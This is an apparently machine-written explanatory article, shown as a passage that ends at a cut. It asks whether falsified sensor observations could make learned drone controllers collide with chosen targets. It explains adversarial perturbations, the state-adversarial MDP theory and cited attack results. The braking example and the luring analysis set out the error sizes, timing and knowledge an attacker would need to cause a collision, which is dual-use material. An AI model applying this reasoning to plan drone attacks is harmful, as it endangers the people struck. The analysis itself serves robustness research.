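# False observations and learned drone control: can autonomous drones be turned into weapons by collision?

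## How an autonomous drone senses, estimates and decides

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that chooses its own flight commands based on its sensor readings. Most small ones are quadrotors, which fly on four propellers and manoeuvre by changing the speed of each. Operators use drones for deliveries, surveillance and disaster response. Their navigation software increasingly relies on reinforcement learning, which fits a controller by trial and error (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025, *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*).

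A drone's software acts on sensor data even when the data is false, so someone who can falsify it might be able to make the drone fly into something. It is harder to say whether that person could also choose what the drone hits, or how much harm the collision would cause. All of this depends on how the drone turns light reaching its camera into changes in motor speed, because an attack has to enter somewhere in that process.

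### One flight, from camera to motors

In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026) flew a DJI Matrice 300, a 6.3 kg commercial quadrotor that spans 0.81 m, between pillars in a field and in a courtyard. The software received a goal, typically a point about 25 m ahead, but no map of the space in between.

The team mounted a stereo camera on the drone. Its two lenses sit side by side, and an object's shift between the two pictures gives its distance. This produces a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. The team discarded readings beyond 20 m, the limit of the camera's useful range, and readings under 0.2 m, where the drone's rotor blades came into view. The camera also contains an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation. For some flights, the drone used a receiver for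 satellite navigation systems such as GPS as well.

No single sensor gives a dependable position. An inertial unit responds fast, but its errors add up over time. A satellite receiver does not drift, but it needs a clear view of the sky. Software called a state estimator therefore combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position, speed and attitude. In most of these flights, the estimator used visual-inertial odometry, which works out the drone's motion from inertial readings and the way scenery moves across successive images.

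Many autopilots use a different estimator, the extended Kalman filter. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, describe its two alternating steps. The filter first predicts the next state from a model of how the drone moves, and then corrects the prediction with a measurement:

$$\hat{x} \leftarrow \hat{x}^{-} + K\,\bigl(z - h(\hat{x}^{-})\bigr)$$

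Here $\hat{x}^{-}$ is the prediction, $z$ is the measurement, and $h(\hat{x}^{-})$ is the measurement expected if the prediction is right. The factor $K$ sets how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. PX4, an open-source autopilot that Jung and colleagues call the most widely used in research and industry, also ignores any measurement that is too far from the expected one. A long run of rejections counts as a sign that the sensor is faulty or spoofed.

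The next step in the chain is the policy, the function that turns this information into a flight command. In the pillar flights it was a neural network with three outputs: forward speed, vertical speed and rate of turn. DJI's flight controller converted those into motor speeds. The whole chain ran 12 times a second, so at the permitted top speed of 3 m/s the drone covered about 25 cm between commands.

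Drones differ in how much of their control software is learned. In *MAD* (2026), the network outputs an acceleration, which other software converts into attitude and thrust for PX4 to carry out. *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues, 2025) replaces PX4's whole cascade of controllers with a network. When a network takes over more of the low-level control, a bad output passes through fewer layers of conventional software before it affects the propellers.

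### State, observation and the closed loop

The state is the true situation of the drone and its surroundings, such as its position, its speed and its distance to obstacles. The observation is the information about that state that the controller receives from sensors and estimators. A policy $\pi$ computes a command from the observation alone, $a_t = \pi(o_t)$. Robotics papers often call the policy's input the "state" too, as Dutta and colleagues do. This is harmless in ordinary engineering, but it hides the difference between state and observation, which an attack exploits.

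Their own results show that a drone's estimated position can be well off its true position even with no attacker present. In all 18 flights with visual-inertial positioning, the estimator placed the drone within 1 m of the goal when it stopped, and the team counted all 18 as successes. Measured with a tape, the drone's average distance from the goal was 2.27 m. The position estimate had at times drifted by as much as 3 m. In six flights with satellite positioning, the average distance fell to 0.81 m. The 100% success rate is therefore based on the estimated position and is only a loose guide to where the drone actually stopped.

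The drift did not make the drone hit a pillar, probably because the depth camera measured the pillars' positions relative to the drone. The position error changed where the drone finished, but the measured distances to obstacles stayed correct. An attacker who wants a collision needs something more effective than random drift and would use an observation perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the observation that leaves the true state unchanged.

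Flight is also a closed loop because each command moves the drone and so changes what it observes next. The policy may correct a wrong turn a twelfth of a second later, when the next depth image arrives, or the turn may put the drone in a position where the next errors are worse. Feeding altered images to a policy one at a time can show that its commands change, but finding out where the drone ends up requires a closed-loop test, in simulation or in the air.

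### Two ways to train a policy

In reinforcement learning nobody specifies the correct command. Designers write a reward, let the policy fly many simulated flights, and adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected sum of future rewards:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes near rewards count for more than distant ones. The designers specify everything they want from the policy through the reward $r$. *E2E-Fly* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system for training quadrotor policies and flying them, uses a typical reward. It rewards the drone for getting closer to the goal, adds a bonus for arrival, and penalises crashes and nearness to obstacles, with a nearness penalty that can grow with the speed of approach. Dutta and colleagues trained on 150 simulated drones at once and counted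 any approach within 1.25 m of an obstacle as a crash. The simulator computes such rewards from the true state, but the policy has to choose commands from observations, so training favours reliance on whatever observations were accurate in the simulator. To prepare the policy for ordinary sensor error, Dutta and colleagues blurred the depth images and added about 2% noise to the positions. Unlike an attack, this noise is not designed to make the drone do anything in particular.

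Imitation learning copies an expert instead. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, minimises the squared difference between the policy's command and the expert's command for the same observation. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors compound, a known weakness of this method. A small mistake takes the robot into situations absent from the demonstrations, where it makes larger mistakes. The expert is often a program given complete information about the simulated world, which the trained policy will not have. In *Deep Neural Pilot on Skydio 2*, the American drone maker Skydio reported an experiment in which the expert was the company's own motion planner. Plain imitation worked in easy scenes but generalised poorly to hard ones. The engineers then weighted each deviation by how heavily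 the planner's own objectives penalised it, so a drift towards an obstacle counted far more than a detour through open air. Three hours of logged flight data was enough to train a network that filmed a subject while avoiding obstacles.

### The usual avoidance network, and the planner it replaces

According to Jung and colleagues, most recent studies of learned avoidance use much the same network. Convolutional layers reduce a depth image to a short list of features. The network then joins those features to a few numbers about the drone's situation, chiefly the distance and direction to the goal, and further layers turn the combined list into a command. The numbers are added late because an image has thousands of values, so a handful of numbers mixed in at the start would have little effect on training.

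In the pillar flights, the image held 192 × 108 depth values, which an encoder reduced to 128. Seven other numbers gave the offset to the goal in three dimensions, the drone's rates of rotation and the angle between its heading and the goal. A memory layer carried information from one moment to the next. *MAD* uses a much coarser depth image, 18 × 32, and measurements of the drone's own motion.

The policy's goal inputs are calculated from the goal $g$ and the estimated position $\hat{p}$. The distance is $\lVert g - \hat{p} \rVert$, and the direction comes from $g - \hat{p}$ and the drone's heading, so any error in the position estimate carries into the policy's input. The effect of that error depends on how the drone detects obstacles. A depth camera measures them directly. The simulated drone of Panda and colleagues instead took its own position from satellite navigation and received the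 positions of other aircraft by radio broadcast, so a false position of its own would make it misjudge where both the goal and the other aircraft were relative to it. The same false position could therefore be a nuisance to a drone with a depth camera but a collision hazard for one that relies on broadcast positions.

A conventional system splits the work into parts that engineers write and test separately. A Skydio product sheet (2023) describes one such system, in which six navigation cameras supply depth for a continuously updated 3D map, deep learning recognises objects, and a motion planner plots a safe path. Such planners commonly generate many paths that the drone could physically fly, discard those that cross occupied space and choose among the rest.

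Sun and colleagues argue that a single network from sensor to command reduces delay and keeps errors from passing between modules. Dutta and colleagues add that classical modules, once joined, respond badly to accumulated errors from estimation, delay and sensor noise. However, the modular design produces a map that an engineer can inspect and a second program can check, which a learned policy usually does not. But the planner depends on observations as completely as the network does, so if the depth image contains an obstacle that is not there, the map will contain it too.

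### Learned flight in 2025 and 2026

Research drones with learned policies now avoid obstacles outdoors, but only over short distances and in small numbers of flights. The field trials of Dutta and colleagues covered a total of 650 m. The reinforcement-learning policy in *CMRL* (2026) flew through forest at about 1.4 m/s, among trunks and added poles only 2 cm thick, after its designers had tuned the image-processing part on some 5,000 real depth images from the woods. *CMRL* reports qualitative results and shows one representative flight. The policy in *PILOT* (2026), which uses imitation learning, flew in woodland and among pillars without any real-world training. *PILOT* describes its indoor flight as a demonstration of feasibility, not a guarantee of robustness.

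Laboratory flights give firmer success counts. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 14 successes in 17 flights across three arenas, with all computation on board. Both failures in the most crowded arena were crashes in dense clutter. The racing policy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) completed every trial on three tracks with its desired speed set to 8 m/s. But a motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, so the trials did not test position estimation, which is hard in outdoor flight.

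These drones sometimes crash even when nobody is attacking them. In simulation, Dutta and colleagues counted 8 crashes in 1,000 flights at a maximum speed of 1 m/s and 110 in 1,000 at 6 m/s. A collision rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same policy, speed and clutter when there is no attack.

Newer vision-language-action models start from a network pre-trained on images and text, and turn a camera view and a written instruction, such as to fly to a certain building, into motion. In *OpenFlyV2*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) ran a one-billion-parameter model entirely on board a DJI M30T. The model produced the next 12 waypoints ten times a second, and a separate flight controller stabilised the aircraft and followed them. The model was trained only on simulated and reconstructed scenes. It succeeded in 48 of 100 real flights at four sites, two of which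 had counterparts among the training scenes.

The 48% success rate measures how often the drone followed its instruction. To succeed, it had to stop near the right landmark within the time limit and, in half of the flights, pass another landmark first. A drone could fail by skipping a landmark or running out of time without hitting anything, so the 52% failure rate is not a crash rate. It does show that such models are far from dependable, and Sa and colleagues still list end-to-end drone models and safety certification among directions for future work.

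### What makers disclose about drones on sale

Product documentation shows a good deal of learning in perception and much less in control. Qualcomm (2021) wrote that the Skydio 2 ran nine deep neural networks on board as part of its autonomy software. In its account of the neural pilot, published after spring 2019, Skydio said that its learning systems had until then only interpreted information about the world, and that the new pilot did not yet outperform the production system. Skydio's current marketing page, *Skydio Autonomy*, is vaguer. It advertises constant mapping, automatic route planning and "predictive AI" trained on nearly a decade of flying hours that "makes the right decision in real time". This could describe either a learned policy or learned perception combined with a conventional planner.

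According to DJI's developer page *Advanced Sensing*, visual sensors and a "visual perception algorithm" help the drone brake, avoid obstacles and hover accurately. This description, too, could fit either kind of software. *Obstacle Avoidance*, a guide on Space.com, treats obstacle avoidance on DJI's consumer drones as a backup to an attentive pilot.

PX4's *Neural Network Control* documents two modules, both marked as experimental, that let a neural network fly a multirotor. One comes with a ready-made policy meant to adapt to any quadrotor. PX4's *Neural Networks* carries the warning "Use at your own risk."

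On this evidence, attacks on learned control policies apply to research aircraft and experimental modules. They may also work on drones on sale, but that would have to be demonstrated. Attacks on learned perception or on the position estimate are more directly relevant to current products, which already use those components.

### The argument in six premises

The claim that someone could turn autonomous drones into weapons by collision needs several things to be true at once.

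1. Outsiders can influence a drone's observations. A person with no access to the aircraft or its software must be able to alter what a camera, depth sensor or satellite receiver reports while the drone is flying.

2. Policies act on the false observations. The drone that stopped more than 2 m from its goal shows that a policy will follow a wrong position estimate. It remains to find out how large an error must be, and how long it must last, before the drone hits something.

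3. An attacker can steer the result to a chosen collision. An induced collision is any collision that an attacker causes, whatever the drone hits. In a chosen collision the attacker has selected the object or person. Sabotage needs only an induced collision, whereas a weapon needs a chosen one.

4. Learning makes this worse. The test is a comparison with a conventional mapper and planner under the same false observations. If learned control turns out to be no weaker, the danger belongs to autonomous flight in general and better-trained policies will not remove it.

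5. The collision does serious harm, and the route is attractive to an attacker. Harm depends on the drone's mass and speed and on what it strikes. Attractiveness depends on how the effort and the odds of success compare with other ways of doing the same damage.

6. Present defences do not stop it. The defences in question include hardened training, cross-checks between sensors, and separate components that override unsafe commands. An attack that works on a bare research policy leaves this premise open until someone repeats it against a drone that has them.

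## What it means to perturb an observation

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces research on false observations to 2017, when Huang and colleagues showed that small changes to the pixels of Atari video games could make learned policies play badly. That year, Lin and colleagues altered only some of the frames, and also lured agents towards states chosen in advance. Behzadan and Munir attacked policies without knowing their inner workings, by exploiting the fact that an image altered to fool one network can also fool another.

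All of these attacks perturbed observations. In Pong, for example, they changed the image the policy received but not the ball's position in the simulator. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalized such attacks as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which later theoretical work has largely adopted.

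### A false state and a true one

An ordinary Markov decision process describes a controller that knows the true state. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for getting from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$, a probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ of ending up in $s'$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Zhang and colleagues added an attacker and a perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains every false state that the attacker can present when the true state is $s$. Each step then runs as follows:

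1. The drone is in the true state $s$.
2. The attacker picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$.
3. The policy draws an action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\hat{s})$.
4. The world moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$, starting from the true state.

The command therefore suits one situation and takes effect in another.

How dangerous the attacker is depends mostly on $B(s)$. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), most related research uses an $L_\infty$ ball, which means that each number in the observation may change by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. This is mathematically convenient but fits drones poorly. GNSS spoofing, which sends false satellite-navigation signals, might move the estimated position by far more than $\epsilon$ while leaving every pixel of the depth image unchanged. The ball would then exclude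 false observations that a spoofer can produce and include many that a spoofer cannot. PX4 also ignores measurements far from their expected values, which further narrows the set a spoofer can produce and makes it depend on what the estimator received earlier.

Given a policy and a perturbation set, the worst-case value equation measures how badly things can go:

$$\tilde{V}_\pi(s)=\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde{V}_\pi(s')\bigr]$$

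On the left, $\tilde{V}_\pi(s)$ is the expected total discounted reward of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ if the attacker makes the most damaging choice at every step. The square bracket holds the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The two sums average over the actions the policy might take and the states that might follow. The minimum means that the attacker chooses the false state that makes this average lowest. The false state $\hat{s}$ appears only as the policy's input, so the movement and the reward still depend on the true state $s$.

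Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from any guess, converges to the answer, since each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. They also showed that for a fixed policy, finding the worst attacker is an ordinary decision problem in which the attacker's actions are the false states and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward.

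No attacker confined to $B(s)$ can push the expected reward below this value. The calculation assumes an attacker who knows the policy and the true state and can rewrite the observation at every step. It measures reward rather than collisions. If the designers attached a small penalty to crashes and a large bonus to arrival, the worst outcome by this measure could be a drone that never arrives.

### Attacks that leave the observation true

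An attacker can also cause a crash without falsifying any observation, for example by changing the command after the policy has computed it. *ASGARD* (2026), a study of drone resilience, treats this as a separate kind of attack from sensor spoofing and from physical forces on the aircraft. Changing commands gives the attacker more freedom than falsifying observations, which can produce only the commands that the policy already gives for some state in the perturbation set. An attacker who controls the commands can make the drone dive even if the policy would not command a dive for any of those states.

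Poisoning happens earlier, during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who manipulates the rewards so that the system learns the policy the attacker wants. The drone may then misbehave even when its observations are accurate.

The 2021 paper also distinguishes its subject from the 2019 work of Gleave and colleagues, who trained opponents to act in ways that make a victim policy fail. The victim observes such an opponent's position correctly. For a drone, the equivalent would be another aircraft flying so strangely that the policy responds badly. Better sensors would not help, because the sensors are already accurate.

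A printed pattern that a camera misreads counts as an observation perturbation if the drone's position and the obstacles around it are unchanged and only the drone's information about them is wrong. This case is harder to classify because the pattern is a real object, so in one sense the world has changed.

### A braking rule and its margin

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 m/s towards a wall and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a = 100/10 = 10$ m. It brakes when the observed distance falls to 12 m, which leaves a margin of 2 m.

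Now suppose an attacker adds $e$ metres to every distance reading. The drone starts braking at a true distance of $12-e$ metres. It still stops in time if $e$ is 2 m or less. Beyond that, up to an overstatement of 12 m, it hits the wall at

$$v_{\text{hit}}=\sqrt{10^2-2\cdot 5\,(12-e)}=\sqrt{10\,(e-2)}\ \text{m/s}.$$

An overstatement of 5 m gives an impact at about 5.5 m/s. Much of that speed comes from the first metre beyond the margin, since an overstatement of 3 m gives 3.2 m/s.

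The false readings do not have to last long. With accurate readings, the drone would brake 12 m from the wall, and it must brake by 10 m to avoid hitting it. At 10 m/s it covers the 2 m between these points in a fifth of a second, which is two or three commands for a controller that runs 12 times a second. If the attacker delays braking by half a second, the drone hits the wall at 5.5 m/s.

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the attacker understates the distance by 5 m, the drone brakes early and stops 7 m from the wall. It may fail to complete its task, but it does not crash.

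This example has no neural network. Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this kind of problem an intrinsic weakness of the policy, as distinct from the fragility of the network that computes it. Engineers could make the drone brake at an observed 15 m, which would tolerate a 5 m overstatement. But the drone would then stop 5 m short of every wall when the readings were accurate, and would have trouble in tight spaces. Whether 15 m is enough depends on how much an attacker can make the sensor overstate the distance, which nobody can work out from the policy alone.

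### Why there may be no best policy

When observations are accurate, an ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that does best from every starting state and needs no randomness. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that neither property is guaranteed when an attacker can alter the observations. Their example has three states. In each, the controller can stay or move on, and moving on leads from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. The controller earns one point for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning a point at every step is worth $1/(1-0.99)=100$ in total. The attacker can present any state as any other.

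| Policy | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attacker, the best policy moves on from state 1, stays in the other two, and earns 100 from any starting state. Under attack, it earns nothing. The attacker presents state 1 as state 2, so the controller stays there, and presents states 2 and 3 as state 1, so the controller leaves them. The same happens to every deterministic policy that responds differently to different observations, because the attacker can always present an observation that triggers the wrong action. The only two deterministic policies that ignore the observation are always staying and always moving on.

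A policy that flips a fair coin also ignores the observation, but it earns 50 from every starting state. If policies are judged by their worst starting state, it beats every deterministic policy. If the controller is sure to start in state 2 or 3, always staying earns twice as much as the coin flip. By the same equation, a weighted coin that stays nine times in ten earns more than the fair coin from every state, with about 61, 66 and 63 from the three states.

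No policy can be best from all three states. It would have to match the 100 points that always staying earns from states 2 and 3. To do that, it would have to stay when it observed state 2 or 3, and also state 1, because the attacker could present state 1 in their place. But always staying earns nothing from state 1.

Choosing actions at random works well here because the attacker can present any observation, which makes the observations worthless. With a smaller perturbation set, an observation still carries information that a policy can use, so this result is not a reason to fly drones randomly.

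Memory can also help. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed an exact policy for a small grid with traps. An attacker could repeatedly drive the agent into traps by shifting its reported position by one square. A policy that remembered earlier observations and was computed against this particular attacker recovered almost all of the reward, but an attacker who knew about the new policy might have changed tactics.

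*Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) settled a question that the 2020 paper had left open. It proved that in the three-state example, no policy is best from every starting state, even with unlimited memory. A best policy does exist once the probability of each starting state is fixed. A drone's designers therefore have to decide how much each starting situation matters before they can look for the most robust policy.

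Li and colleagues are more optimistic. They proved that if the best action is the same in the true state and every false state in the perturbation set, the ordinary best policy is also the best policy under attack. They argue that exceptions are so rare in complex tasks that they hardly matter. Their experiments used Atari games and simulated robots, and the claim may well hold for small changes to a game screen. But the braking drone is an exception. It has to brake at a true distance of 10 m, and it should fly on at an observed distance of 15 m. If the attacker can add up to 5 m, this conflict arises over several metres of every approach to a wall, where the drone must brake to avoid a collision.

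### How much a shift in commands can cost

Even where no best policy exists, it would be useful to know how much an attacker can take from a given policy. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper limit:

$$\max_{s}\bigl[V_\pi(s)-\tilde{V}_\pi(s)\bigr]\;\le\;\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\bigr)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

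Here $V_\pi(s)$ is the policy's value without an attacker, so the left-hand side is the largest loss from any starting state. $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, which measures how far the action probabilities shift when the false state replaces the true one. It is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, and runs from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. For the coin flip the distance is 0, so the attacker causes no loss. More generally, a policy whose action probabilities hardly change within the perturbation set cannot lose much value, and some training methods build on this idea.

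The bound is a very weak guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is $2\times(1+9{,}900)=19{,}802$. But with those settings all values lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200. The bound is tighter than this limit only when the shift in probabilities is below $200/19{,}802$, or about 0.01.

Few policies would meet that condition. For a deterministic policy, any false state that changes the command even slightly makes the distance 1 and the bound useless. Suppose instead that a policy draws its speed command from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. A false observation that moves the centre of the curve by just 5 mm/s gives a distance of 0.01.

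A shorter planning horizon tightens the bound. At a discount factor of 0.9, the constant falls to 182 and the bound is informative for shifts of up to about 0.11. However, this discount factor gives most of the weight to the next ten or so steps, which take less than a second at 12 commands a second. A drone needs to look further ahead than that to avoid obstacles at speed.

A policy may be far more robust than a weak bound guarantees, so measuring the actual loss requires tests.

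### Abrupt changes inside the perturbation set

The braking rule fails predictably. Overstating the distance by up to 2 m is harmless, and larger errors do more damage as they grow. A learned policy may handle a 3 m error well and still respond to some much smaller change in its depth image with a completely different command.

This is partly because the image contains so many numbers. A network computes its output from weighted sums of its inputs, and the depth image in the pillar flights of Dutta and colleagues had 192 × 108 = 20,736 values. Suppose that the weights in one sum are of equal size and that each value changes by the same small amount. If the changes are randomly up or down, most of their effects cancel, and the total is typically about √20,736 = 144 times the effect of a single change. If every change pushes the sum in the same direction, the total is 20,736 times that effect,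 which is 144 times the typical random total. Real networks have many layers and unequal weights, so the ratio will differ, but the reason for the gap is the same.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues changed each pixel on the screen of Atari games by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, using full knowledge of the network to choose the changes. A standard policy's score in Pong fell from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. In Freeway, the average score dropped from 34 to 0.

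Those attacks set every pixel of every frame, which a person standing in front of a drone's camera cannot do. A drone may recover from a single bad command, but in the braking example two or three in a row were enough to make the collision unavoidable.

### Random noise and worst-case errors

Ordinary sensor error follows probabilities that do not depend on the policy. The standard theory of control with imperfect sensors, the partially observable Markov decision process, relies on this assumption. An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing errors based on the policy and the current state.

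Suppose the braking drone takes 12 readings a second and keeps braking once it has started. If each reading contains an independent random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 m, the drone brakes too late in only about 1 to 3 approaches out of 100, because it takes many readings before the 10 m point and needs only one below 12 m to start braking. If an attacker instead adds a constant 3 m to every reading, the drone hits the wall every time.

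Measurements on learned policies show a similar gap. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested policies for four simulated walking and running robots against random noise and against a trained attacker network, with the same limit on the size of the errors in both cases. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs.

| Simulated robot | No attack | Random noise | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
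| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

Noise reduced the four-legged Ant's reward by about 7%, while the learned attacker made the Ant walk backwards, away from its goal. The attack required no knowledge of the policy's inner workings, but it did require running the policy many times and changing every observation.

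Testing with a weak attack, like testing with noise, can make a policy look safer than it is. An older attack, published by Pattanaik and colleagues in 2018, left Ant with a reward of 4,934, so a tester who tried nothing stronger would have thought the policy fairly safe.

*Learning to Fly* (Jamwal and Chebrolu, 2026) tested drone control under random noise only. The researchers trained simulated quadrotors to keep a target in the centre of the camera image and at a set distance. The policy received three visual cues, which were the target's horizontal and vertical offset in the image and its distance, and nine numbers describing the drone's speed, rotation and tilt. The researchers added random errors with an average of zero to the visual cues. The standard deviation was 0.2 on a normalised scale, which for the horizontal offset is a fifth of the image's width. Two learned policies lost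 27% and 25% of their reward but completed about 97% of flights without a flight failure. Two conventional controllers lost 37% and 39% of their reward and completed 87% and 85% of flights.

This is good evidence that the learned policies tolerate a lot of visual noise, and Jamwal and Chebrolu claim only robustness to degraded sensing and control. It does not show that the policies would resist an attacker. If the errors are drawn independently at each step, as is usual, they largely average out over a second or two of flight. A constant error of the same size would not average out, and would probably lead the drone to hold the target well off centre.

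The noise also did not change the nine numbers the policy uses to keep the drone in the air. In a separate experiment, Jamwal and Chebrolu trained a policy without those nine, and the share of flights completed fell from 97.1% to 4.4%. A policy with only those nine completed every flight, although it was much worse at centring the target. The 97% under visual noise is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if someone falsified the speed or tilt readings.

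A test of resistance would have to search for the most damaging errors within a stated limit, over whole flights and across every input an attacker could plausibly reach. If the search found nothing, a stronger search might still find damaging errors, as one did with Ant.

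## From a failed flight to a chosen collision

The learned attacker made the simulated Ant walk backwards and lose all its reward, but this does not show that an attacker can make a drone collide with something. An attack on a drone can have any of four outcomes: worse performance, loss of the aircraft, an induced collision or a chosen collision. Each requires more control from the attacker than the one before, and demonstrating one may provide little evidence that the next is possible.

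### What each outcome requires

A drone that performs worse arrives late, stops in the wrong place or never arrives, but it keeps flying. An attacker may not need to know the policy or the surroundings, since a constant error in the position estimate will send a drone to the wrong spot almost anywhere. The attack may not have to be continuous. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) altered about a quarter of the frames in five Atari games and reduced the agents' reward as much as an attack on every frame did. They attacked only when the network scored one action much higher than another, which required access to the network's output.

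Loss of the aircraft means that the drone falls, flies away or comes down where its operator cannot recover it. The attacker has to push it past the point where its controller can stabilise it, or keep misdirecting it until the battery runs out. Knowing the controller helps the attacker do this, but knowing the surroundings hardly matters. A falling drone also hits the ground, but the attacker does not need to steer it there, so a fall counts as loss of the aircraft rather than a chosen collision. Worse performance alone does not show that the aircraft would be lost, because a drone that wanders until its time runs out may still land safely.

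To cause a collision, an attacker has to bring the drone close to an obstacle, or wait until its route passes one, and then defeat its avoidance until it can no longer stop or turn. In the braking example, a half-second delay was enough, but only at the right moment. The attacker therefore has to know where the drone is relative to its surroundings, or keep up the false observations and rely on luck. Bringing a drone down in an open field does not show that an attacker can meet these requirements.

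A chosen collision requires the drone to reach one particular object or person without hitting anything else first. The attacker has to know the true positions of the drone and the target, predict how the policy will respond to each false observation, and correct the course when the drone does something unexpected. The attacker has to keep doing this until the drone can no longer avoid the target. If the target moves, the attacker has to track it too.

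The probability of a chosen collision with an object $g$ can never exceed the probability of an induced collision:

$$\Pr(\text{first contact is with } g)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{contact with anything})$$

An attack can cause collisions much more often than it hits a chosen target. Suppose an attack completely disables a drone's avoidance, and the drone then always hits one of ten posts, each equally often. The attack causes a collision every time, but it hits any particular post only one time in ten. An experimenter who reports the 100% collision rate and mentions which post the drone hit has not shown that the attacker could choose that post.

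### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Researchers call an attack untargeted if it only tries to make the system do badly, and targeted if it tries to produce a result that the attacker specified. For a policy that acts over many steps, the two aims can be written as

$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \min\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(s_{t+H},\,s_g)\bigr]$$

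Both attackers choose false observations from the perturbation set. The untargeted attacker wants to minimize the total reward, while the targeted attacker wants the state after $H$ steps to be as close as possible to a designated state $s_g$, measured by the distance $D$.

An untargeted attack can help its victim. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* about earlier attacks on DroNet, a network that predicts a steering angle and the probability of a collision. Those attacks pushed the predictions as far from the truth as possible. If the way ahead is clear, the largest possible error is a false collision warning, which would presumably make a drone slow down.

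The word "targeted" can also be misleading, because the target may be a network's output, a command, a state or a physical object. An attack that shifts a network's estimate of a person's position two metres to the left is a targeted attack on the network's output. Whether the drone then flies left, and what it encounters there, depends on the rest of the control loop.

Lin and colleagues introduced the idea of luring a learned agent to a designated state. Their attack predicted how the game would develop, planned a series of actions that would lead to that state, and altered each frame so that the agent would take the next planned action. It planned again after every step, so one failure did not ruin the attempt. Replanning matters because an attack that had to succeed on each of 40 steps, with a 99% chance at each, would succeed in only 67% of attempts.

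The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games when the designated state was up to about 40 steps away. It did worse in *Seaquest* and *ChopperCommand*, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict. Wind, traffic and people would make an outdoor drone's future similarly hard to predict.

Lin and colleagues mention that such an attack could make a self-driving car hit a certain obstacle, but they did not test this. They generated each designated state by playing random actions from the same starting point, so the agent could always reach it in the time available. They counted an attack as successful if the final screen was close enough to the designated one. Much of a game screen may stay the same, so the two images could match fairly well even if the agent's figure was in the wrong place. For a drone that acts 12 times a second, as in the pillar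 flights, 40 steps last 3.3 seconds and cover 10 m at 3 m/s. That is enough to hit something nearby, but far too little to bring a drone across a city.

Luring also has a limit that more planning cannot remove. In a true state $s$, an attacker who falsifies observations can obtain only the commands in the set

$$A_B(s)=\{\pi(\hat{s}) : \hat{s}\in B(s)\}$$

A chosen collision is possible only if some sequence of commands from these sets, one at each step, takes the drone to the target. Suppose no false observation in the perturbation set can turn a drone more than 5° from its intended course. Over 25 m, the attacker can then move it sideways by at most 25 × tan 5° ≈ 2.2 m. The attacker could perhaps make it clip a pillar that it would have passed closely, but could not make it hit a person standing 10 m to the side. The drone's route, the attacker's access to the sensors and the policy's behaviour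 therefore limit the choice of targets.

### Lost reward and lost separation
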